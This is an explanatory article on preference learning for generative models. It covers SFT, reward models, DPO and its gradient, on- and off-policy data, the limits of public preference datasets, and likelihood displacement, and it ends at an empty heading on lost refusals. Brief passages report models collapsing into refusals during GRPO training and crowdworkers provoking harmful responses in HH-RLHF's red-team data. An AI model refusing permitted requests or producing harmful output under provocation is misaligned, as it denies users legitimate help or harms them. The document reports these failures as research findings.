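# Expert demonstrations and model-generated negatives in preference learning

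## Background: learning from demonstrations and from preference pairs

Preference learning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair counts as better, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents, and imitation, in which it learns from examples of good answers. A preference dataset collected once stays fixed, but the model soon begins to produce responses that aren't in it. One remedy uses an expert's answer as the better response in each pair and an answer sampled from the model during training as the worse one. This method combines two older ones, learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons.

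### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat it as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The prompt and the text so far make up the situation, and the next token is the action. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over its tokens:

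$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_3\mid x,\,y_1,\,y_2)\cdots$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are the response's tokens in order, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Such products are very small, so the formulas below use logarithms, which turn them into sums. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −35. An image generator is a policy in the same sense, because it defines a distribution over images given a text prompt.

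A demonstration is a response that an expert, either a person or a stronger model, gives as an example to follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of demonstrations by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over the prompts and demonstrations in the dataset. This is the loss of pretraining applied to different data, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises. In practice developers leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to predict them. The expert has changed over the years. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe of 2024 from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million,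 most of them generated by other models.

SFT uses no negatives. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the rest, but the loss does not specify which ones become less likely. A subtly wrong answer that the model already favours may remain almost as likely as before. The model also trains only on continuing the expert's sentences, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including bad ones.

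### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this observation in *Direct Preference Optimization* to motivate learning from comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ (the positive, or "chosen") and a worse response $y_l$ (the negative, or "rejected").

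To learn from such pairs one needs a link between the quality of responses and the outcome of comparisons. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a numerical reward $r$ and makes the outcome depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

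Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher, its chance is 73% when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show how much two responses differ in reward but not whether either is good.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers typically start it from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The objective has a second term:

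$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model that the policy started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the policy's log-probability for the response minus the reference model's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and might end up repeating a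 few high-scoring answers.

### The DPO loss

RLHF in this form needs a separate reward model and a loop that samples from the policy throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues removed both in 2023 with direct preference optimization (DPO). Their derivation starts from a known solution of the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

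In words, take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which makes the formula useless as a recipe. Solved for the reward, though, it becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

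and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses of a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself. Let $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

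Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ the implicit reward of a response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. The loss falls as the positive's implicit reward pulls ahead of the negative's. Its gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

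The optimizer moves against the gradient, so the first term in the last bracket raises the positive's probability, as SFT would, and the second lowers the negative's. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as they favor the positive by a wider margin. SFT has no such weight and keeps raising the probability of every demonstration at full strength. The β scales the whole step.

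Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" The positive is "about 70 °C" and the negative is "100 °C". The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −12 and −9, so it produces the wrong answer about twenty times as often as the right one. Let β be 0.1. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

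After some training steps, the policy assigns a log-probability of −10 to the positive and −12 to the negative, changes of +2 and −3. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The loss has dropped to 0.474 and the weight to 0.38. The positive is now about seven times as probable as the negative.

Two other outcomes for the same pair show how little the loss determines the final probabilities. If the log-probabilities had moved only to −11 for the right answer and −10 for the wrong one, the margin would be positive and the loss lower than at the start. The policy would still give the wrong answer more often, because the loss measures change from the reference model, not the final odds. If the log-probabilities had instead moved to −15 and −17, the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the right answer would be twenty times rarer than before training. The lost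 probability would have gone to responses outside the pair. Lambert describes this simultaneous drop in both responses' probabilities as one of DPO's core problems in practice.

β also controls how quickly the weight falls. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 only when the two changes in log-probability differ by about 29; at β = 1, it does so when they differ by about 3. With a large β, training therefore stops driving the two changes apart sooner, which keeps the policy near the reference model. According to Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, practitioners often choose β between 0.03 and 0.1, at which the weight can stay near one half for a long time.

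Rafailov and colleagues tested the loss on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards. In summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, which suggests that much of the useful information in that dataset was in the negatives. When the experimenters dropped the weight, the model's text could degenerate. DPO has since become a standard tool, mainly because it is simple and needs little compute. In a survey of later comparisons, Lambert places DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning and considers the choice of data far more important than the choice among DPO-like losses.

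### Collection, samples and labels

In DPO's outline, the reference model generates two responses and a person chooses between them. The 2023 experiments mostly reused public datasets instead, with summaries from a different, similarly trained model and dialogues from an unknown one. The loss allows this because it accepts any two responses with a label. But this leaves three separate questions about a pair, which the literature tends to treat as one.

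Preference learning methods differ in when their data arrive. With offline collection, the dataset is complete before training starts, while with online collection, new pairs arrive as the policy changes. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the difference formally. Offline, all responses come from the initial policy $\pi_0$, and the fitted model has no influence on the dataset. Online, the responses in round $t$ come from $\pi_t$, the policy resulting from feedback in all earlier rounds.

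Training data also differ in who or what produced the responses. On-policy samples come from the current policy, and off-policy samples come from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues treat this distinction as separate from when the data are collected, and by their definition SFT is off-policy learning even if an earlier version of the model wrote the demonstrations. Pairs sampled from the SFT model just before training are offline, but they are on-policy at the first step and become off-policy once the model is updated. If an expert keeps writing new answers during training, those data are online and off-policy.

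Training responses can be stale to different degrees. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one copy of the model to generate responses and another to learn from them, and synchronize the two every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline with no synchronization, and they also try 5, 10 and 100. DPO can be used with any of these settings because its loss doesn't restrict how the responses are generated. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also vary the source of the responses, changing only the distribution they come from while keeping fixed a loss closely related to DPO's.

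Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition of "online" and defines it by whether feedback arrives in real time. It notes that some researchers count even RLHF as offline if its reward model never changes. *Humanline* (2025) follows a common shorthand in which "online" means online and on-policy, and "offline" means offline and off-policy. This shorthand works when both responses in a pair have the same origin, but not when an old demonstration is paired with a fresh sample, because the demonstration is offline and off-policy while the sample is online and on-policy.

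Preference pairs also differ in where the label comes from. In a labelled preference, a person, a reward model or a language model has compared the two responses. In the online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues, as *SAIL* (2026) describes it, the policy generates two responses and a language model picks one. An assumed preference is based only on the source of each response. Lambert gives an example from the training data of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open language models. The chosen responses come from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The larger model will nearly always write the better answer, but its answer is labelled as chosen even when it is worse.

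Assumed labels also change what the policy learns. The derivation of DPO treats each label as the outcome of a comparison that the better response usually wins. If the label records only which source wrote each response, the implicit reward measures how much a response resembles one source rather than the other. This tracks quality only to the extent that the sources differ in quality and little else, since a consistent difference in length or tone would distinguish them just as well.

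### Four ways to build a pair

| How the pair is built | Who supplies the information about quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from a fixed dataset | Whoever labelled the pairs before training | Human-labelled summaries in Rafailov and colleagues |
| Both responses from the policy, ranked by a judge | The judge, during training | Reward model or answer checker in Lanchantin and colleagues |
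| A demonstration against a policy sample, with no judge | The expert, whose response counts as better by assumption | Fixed answers by people or stronger models in Pan and colleagues |
| A mixture of these | Each source, for its share of the pairs | 10–20% on-policy data in Pan and colleagues |

With a fixed dataset, labelling ends before training starts, so no one evaluates what the policy writes later. A judge can evaluate these new responses, but it has to be right about them, and it can only choose among answers the policy already produces. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues score samples with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. For mathematics, a program checks the final answers, and they pair a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. Training skips a problem when its samples are all correct or all wrong, because no pair can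 be formed.

Preference datasets often mix on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained, with responses from other sources. Tülu 3's preference data include some on-policy responses alongside responses from many other models. Pan and colleagues replace part of an existing dataset with pairs whose rejected responses are on-policy. They limit this part to 20% because earlier work had found that relying heavily on on-policy data can destabilize training.

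Pairing a demonstration with a policy sample removes the need for a judge. Pan and colleagues draw the positive from a fixed distribution $\pi^*(y_w\mid x)$ of good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and the negative from the current policy $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Self-play fine-tuning is a version that works in rounds and takes each round's negatives from the model produced by the previous round. Demonstrations can include responses the policy would hardly ever write, which matters for coverage, or how well the data represent the responses a good policy would give. The negatives are examples of what the policy currently writes, including its mistakes.

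However, the expert never sees that negative, so a demonstration indicates that the expert's answer is good but not whether anything is wrong with the policy's answer. Early in training, the assumption that the expert's response is better will usually hold. It holds less often as the policy improves. If the policy comes to write exactly as the expert does, the label gives no information about which response is better.

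## What a fixed preference dataset leaves out

Developers who don't want to assume that the expert's response is always better can train on pairs that someone has compared. To build such a dataset, they collect prompts, generate candidate responses, recruit annotators, record the annotators' choices and freeze the result. Each step leaves out something that more training on the same data can't restore.

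A dataset can be narrow in its prompts, responses or annotators, and widening one doesn't widen the others. For instance, if every candidate answer to a grieving user is secular, recruiting annotators from more countries won't reveal how many would have preferred a religious one.

### Four public datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built from conversations between crowdworkers and its own models. At each turn the worker chose between two responses. Workers seeking help picked the more helpful and honest one, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced people with GPT-4, which scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

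To find disagreement, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to raise subjects that mattered to them or divided their communities, and to rate the answers on a sliding scale. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged which images people chose while using a web app to make pictures for themselves.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of candidates | Who judged | Size |
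|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, during the chat | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers | About 160,000 comparisons |
| UltraFeedback | Six public datasets | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,025 pairs from 63,967 prompts |
| PRISM | Participants | 21 models, up to four per opening prompt | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated responses in 8,011 conversations |
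| Pick-a-Pic | App users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 6,394 app users | 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts |

Pick-a-Pic's size differs between versions. Kirstain and colleagues ran their experiments on 583,747 training examples, while the second public version has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators.

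### Narrow prompts

A dataset may cover fewer kinds of request than its number of pairs suggests. Pick-a-Pic has about 14 rankings for every prompt. UltraFeedback's prompts come from earlier collections such as UltraChat and ShareGPT, so adding it to data built on those collections repeats some of the requests. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), HH-Golden keeps HH-RLHF's prompts and replaces the preferred responses with better ones.

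Some gaps are deliberate. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing phrases from a list of unsafe terms. Cui and colleagues added no conversations aimed at safety and warn that models trained on their data may still behave badly when users try to provoke them.

The choice of prompts also affects which model looks best. PRISM's participants held unguided conversations on any subject, as well as conversations about their values and about controversial topics. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, which tended to be about subjects like recipes and travel. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

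### Narrow responses

Annotators can choose only among the candidates they are shown. For the core of HH-RLHF (44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons), one model supplied all the candidates. In PRISM, several models answered the opening prompt, but in later turns participants saw two samples from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these samples were more alike in style and content than the opening answers and received closer scores. They also told every model to stay within 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings, so PRISM can't show what people want from a long answer.

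Cui and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to vary the candidate responses. For each prompt, they drew four of their 17 models at random and gave each one a randomly selected principle to follow. They also included models of different sizes from the same family, which write in a similar style but differ in quality, because a model trained on the data might otherwise learn to reward one family's style.

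Varied candidates can still form uninformative pairs. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan et al., 2025) argues that a choice between two good images reveals little about what users want, since both already satisfy them, and that two poor images include no example worth following. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by only 0.2, annotators pick the better one 55% of the time, whether both are good or both are poor. About 400 people would have to judge the same pair for that 55% to be two standard errors above chance, but HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt.

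At the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, so it favours one poor response over another as strongly as it favours an excellent response over a poor one.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart and that the dataset contained few of them. The workers who were trying to provoke harmful responses also kept choosing the worse response, which made each conversation deteriorate further. The team considered this useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

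The form of the label also affects what a dataset leaves out. HH-RLHF's interface let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Pick-a-Pic allows ties. PRISM records a score from 1 to 100 for each response, so it can show when every response in a set was poor. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether preference strength is informative, using HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset with several annotators per pair. It sets one annotator aside, keeps the pairs on which the others agree, and checks whether the strength of their preference predicts that annotator's choice. The results support using strength labels, but they don't show that the steps on the scale are equal.

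### The response nobody generated

No label, however detailed, covers a response that wasn't among the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who can choose an apple or a banana but wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Their choice is sincere, but it doesn't reveal that they want a mamey. HH-Golden shows that better candidates can be easy to produce, since its makers generated them for prompts already in HH-RLHF.

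Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, put the problem in mathematical form. Suppose a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ features describes each response, and a user's reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $w$ holds the user's unknown preferences. A comparison gives information about $w$ only along the difference between the two responses:

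$$z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2),\qquad M=\sum_{\text{pairs}} z\,z^\top$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $M$, written $\lambda$, measures how much information the dataset contains about the direction it covers worst. For a single user, known bounds on the learner's shortfall from the best possible reward scale with $\sqrt{d/\lambda}$. If the dataset never pairs a religious answer with a secular one, collecting more pairs of the same kind barely changes $\lambda$.

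Liu and colleagues prove that in a badly unbalanced dataset, one comparison selected for the weak direction can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones. Their experiment began with 20% of the data and added comparisons over 500 rounds. Selecting them this way beat random selection by 58%, measured by that shortfall.

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined how much missing candidate responses matter in everyday chatbot use. They first surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 ordinary prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The team generated the other three to express different values, one at each end of a scale and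 one in the middle.

The analysis uses two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, participation in decisions). In every country, people's choices were most common near the middle but spread widely over all four combinations of these values. Countries hardly differed, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

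These results omit the cases in which people picked Llama's default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, about half in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two candidates of that kind to choose from. With the default included, preferences lean towards self-expression, though a substantial group still favours survival values. The survey therefore shows that many people want a different answer when they can get one, but it doesn't show that most people dislike the default.

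The team then sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 models, and GPT-4o classified them by the values they expressed. GPT-4o classified 80–91% of labelled examples correctly. In English, almost all the models' average scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people surveyed scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. When a model generated four candidates independently, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values.

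Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, generates the candidates together, so that one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%. Given the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its independent answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down.

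To see whether this changes what a model can learn, the team built three versions of PRISM with the same prompts but different candidate responses. GPT-4o labelled each version in the role of an annotator with one particular set of values, and later used those values to compare the trained model with the original. The table gives the win rates of Llama 3.1 8B against the original model after SFT and DPO, where 50% means no change.

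| Values the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than giving one model a better instruction, because the models' default answers were similar. The team also tried SFT alone, examples in the prompt, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several fresh samples from the policy against one another. Across the four methods, two model sizes and four sets of values, negatively correlated candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases.

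The experiment gives stronger evidence that training on independent samples can fail than that the new sampling method fixes the problem. One judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the failures. Training on independent samples often couldn't teach even that judge's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues concede that their evidence for the new method is weaker, since they tested it only on the two value scales. The GRPO runs also differed in their KL penalties, because some models trained on independent samples collapsed into refusals without a stronger one.

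They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each.

The dataset had other limits. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the candidate responses. It also drafted the preset prompts and was told to avoid health, politics and several other subjects, although annotators also wrote their own prompts. Every annotator had to know some English, 69% of those in India were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

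### Narrow annotators and noisy labels

HH-RLHF relied on few people. Early in the project, about 20 workers produced 80% of the data, and Zhang and colleagues put the total number of workers at 115. Bai and colleagues vetted workers by the quality of their writing, not their labels. They later found that workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

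UltraFeedback has one annotator, GPT-4, which was also among the 17 models whose answers it scored. In a check on 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three test sets, GPT-4 agreed with each of three students an average of 59.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because ties counted as a third option. The students agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time. GPT-4 can therefore stand in for one of these students about as well as another student could, but the check doesn't show how well it represents anyone else.

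PRISM has a much broader group of annotators, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they still skew White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. They used PRISM to simulate a small group picking a model for everybody. A model picked by men alone tended to suit other people less well than one picked by a representative sample. No model was the majority's top choice, either. In the US sample, participants ranked the most popular model first only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

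Some disagreement between annotators is a real difference in preference, and a single label per pair can't distinguish it from error. In Pick-a-Pic, outsiders predicting users' choices scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing. They saw the prompt and both images but didn't know what the user had hoped for.

An audit can distinguish annotators' errors from real differences in preference only if several identifiable annotators judge each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. It finds that the two groups disagree substantially on individual pairs, and that rankings of a few models hide this disagreement. The same test is impossible on PRISM, where each conversation has one participant, and on HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without identifying annotators. PRISM does link each person's choices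 to a detailed profile, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets are suitable for studying fine-tuning for individual users.

Removing careless annotators would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, and measures how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random baseline. Most people were more consistent than the baseline, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of careless annotators to remove.

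### What fresh samples can repair

Once developers freeze a dataset, its prompts, responses and annotators all come from one period. PRISM's conversations date from November and December 2023, so it contains no answers from later models. Anthropic kept adding to its dataset for about five weeks, retraining its models roughly weekly and showing the new ones to crowdworkers. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and, judging by Anthropic's own reward models, many more high-quality responses. It added no new comparisons from workers trying to provoke harmful responses.

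Sampling negatives from the policy keeps the responses up to date without new rounds of collection. However, it adds no new prompts or annotators, and it widens the range of responses only as far as the policy's own outputs vary. One condition in Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this limit. Llama 3.3 70B, trained with DPO on judged samples of its own, won only 50–59% of comparisons with the original model, depending on the values the judge favoured. When its own samples were negatively correlated, it won 64–87%. The model could write the missing answers, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

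An expert can supply a missing answer, such as a religious consolation, by demonstrating it, but the answers added to the data then depend on who the experts are. Using a stronger language model in place of the expert may not add much variety, since the commercial models among the 21 that Zhang and colleagues studied expressed the same narrow range of values as the open ones.

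## What happens to responses the dataset does not contain

Training on a preference dataset also changes the probabilities of responses that aren't in it, so a bad answer can become more common even if no one has judged it.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt. Answer A is the expert's demonstration, which the model gives with probability 0.01. Answer B is a bad answer with probability 0.60. Answer C is also bad and has probability 0.39, but it doesn't appear in the dataset.

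Models compute probabilities from scores called logits. A softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities sum to one. If every answer has its own logit, then $\log\pi(A)-\log\pi(B)$ equals A's logit minus B's, and this difference is the only part of the DPO loss for this pair that changes in training. A training step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged.

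If each step raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 1, the first step multiplies A's share by $e$ (about 2.72) and divides B's by $e$. This gives 0.027 for A and 0.221 for B, while C stays at 0.39. Dividing each number by their total, 0.638, gives the second row of the table.

| | A (expert) | B (common, bad) | C (bad, not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| After one step, A over B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
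| After a second step, A over B again | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| After a second step, A over C instead | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

B's probability fell by 0.25 in the first step. C gained 0.22 of that and A only 0.03. The training loss fell as intended, because A became more likely relative to B, but the model now gives C, the unlabelled bad answer, most of the time.

A second step on the fixed pair brings C's probability to 0.72. If training instead samples a new negative from the policy, C is the most likely draw, and lowering its logit cuts its probability to 0.33. One new negative isn't enough, though, because this step doesn't lower B's logit, and B recovers to 0.50. After four steps with B, C, B and C as the negatives, A reaches 0.80, compared with 0.58 after four steps on the fixed pair, which leave C at 0.41.

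Training on the fixed pair eventually reaches that result in this example, provided the steps stay the same size. A small step raises C's probability whenever B is more probable than A. This is usually the case at the start of training on demonstrations that the model would rarely have written itself.

### A theorem that says otherwise

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears among the dataset's candidates. The proof does not depend on the reward being high, so the theorem should also apply to C, but C's probability rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in one step.

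The proof assumes that the log-ratio between policy and reference model, $\Delta(y)$ in the notation used earlier, can vary freely for each response. The loss has zero derivative with respect to the log-ratio of an uncovered response, so under this assumption that log-ratio does not change. But the log-ratios can't vary freely, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Gradient descent changes the logits, or the parameters that produce them, and the softmax then rescales the probability of every response.

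The proof drops terms proportional to the square of the step size as negligible, but the rescaling is not one of them. If A's logit rises by a small amount $\delta$ and B's falls by the same amount, C's log-probability changes by about $\delta\,(\pi(B)-\pi(A))$, which is proportional to $\delta$.

The theorem is correct about logits in a model with a separate logit for each response, and its practical lesson also holds. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is excellent but has probability 0.001 and is also missing from the data. Training on A and B multiplies the probabilities of C and D by the same factor, so D stays hundreds of times less likely than C however long training continues. The same correction applies to the paper's companion result, that a covered response becomes more probable whenever the model underestimates how often it wins.

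### When the preferred response loses probability too

In the example, a step that raises A's logit and lowers B's can't reduce A's probability. In real language models, preferred responses often do lose probability, because all the logits depend on the same parameters and a change made for one response also alters the logits for others.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though the preference loss is also falling. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

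Researchers had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, the length of responses and the initial round of SFT. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, with and without SFT beforehand. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as "yes".

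Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. It turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and has a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. The logit of any other token then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two answers have in common. In a simplified case, tokens lie on a line from denial to assent, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting the rejected answer, "Never", from the preferred answer, "No", gives +1, which points towards "Yes". One step of that size changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. If the probabilities started at 0.6 for "No", 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "Never", "Yes" rises to 0.78 and "No" falls to 0.21. The loss still falls, because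 "No" goes from 6 times as likely as "Never" to 16 times.

The same arithmetic can produce good results. If the line measured quality, with a fair answer at 1, a good one at 2 and an excellent one at 3, training on "good over fair" would raise the excellent answer most, even if it was missing from the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Importance of Online Data* with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. The preference pairs covered only 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response.

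They then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave the model no information about another. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but now it did so regardless of their quality. A fall in the preferred response's probability therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. That depends on which responses gain probability, which Razin and colleagues concede is hard to predict for ordinary text.

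### Similar pairs and lost refusals

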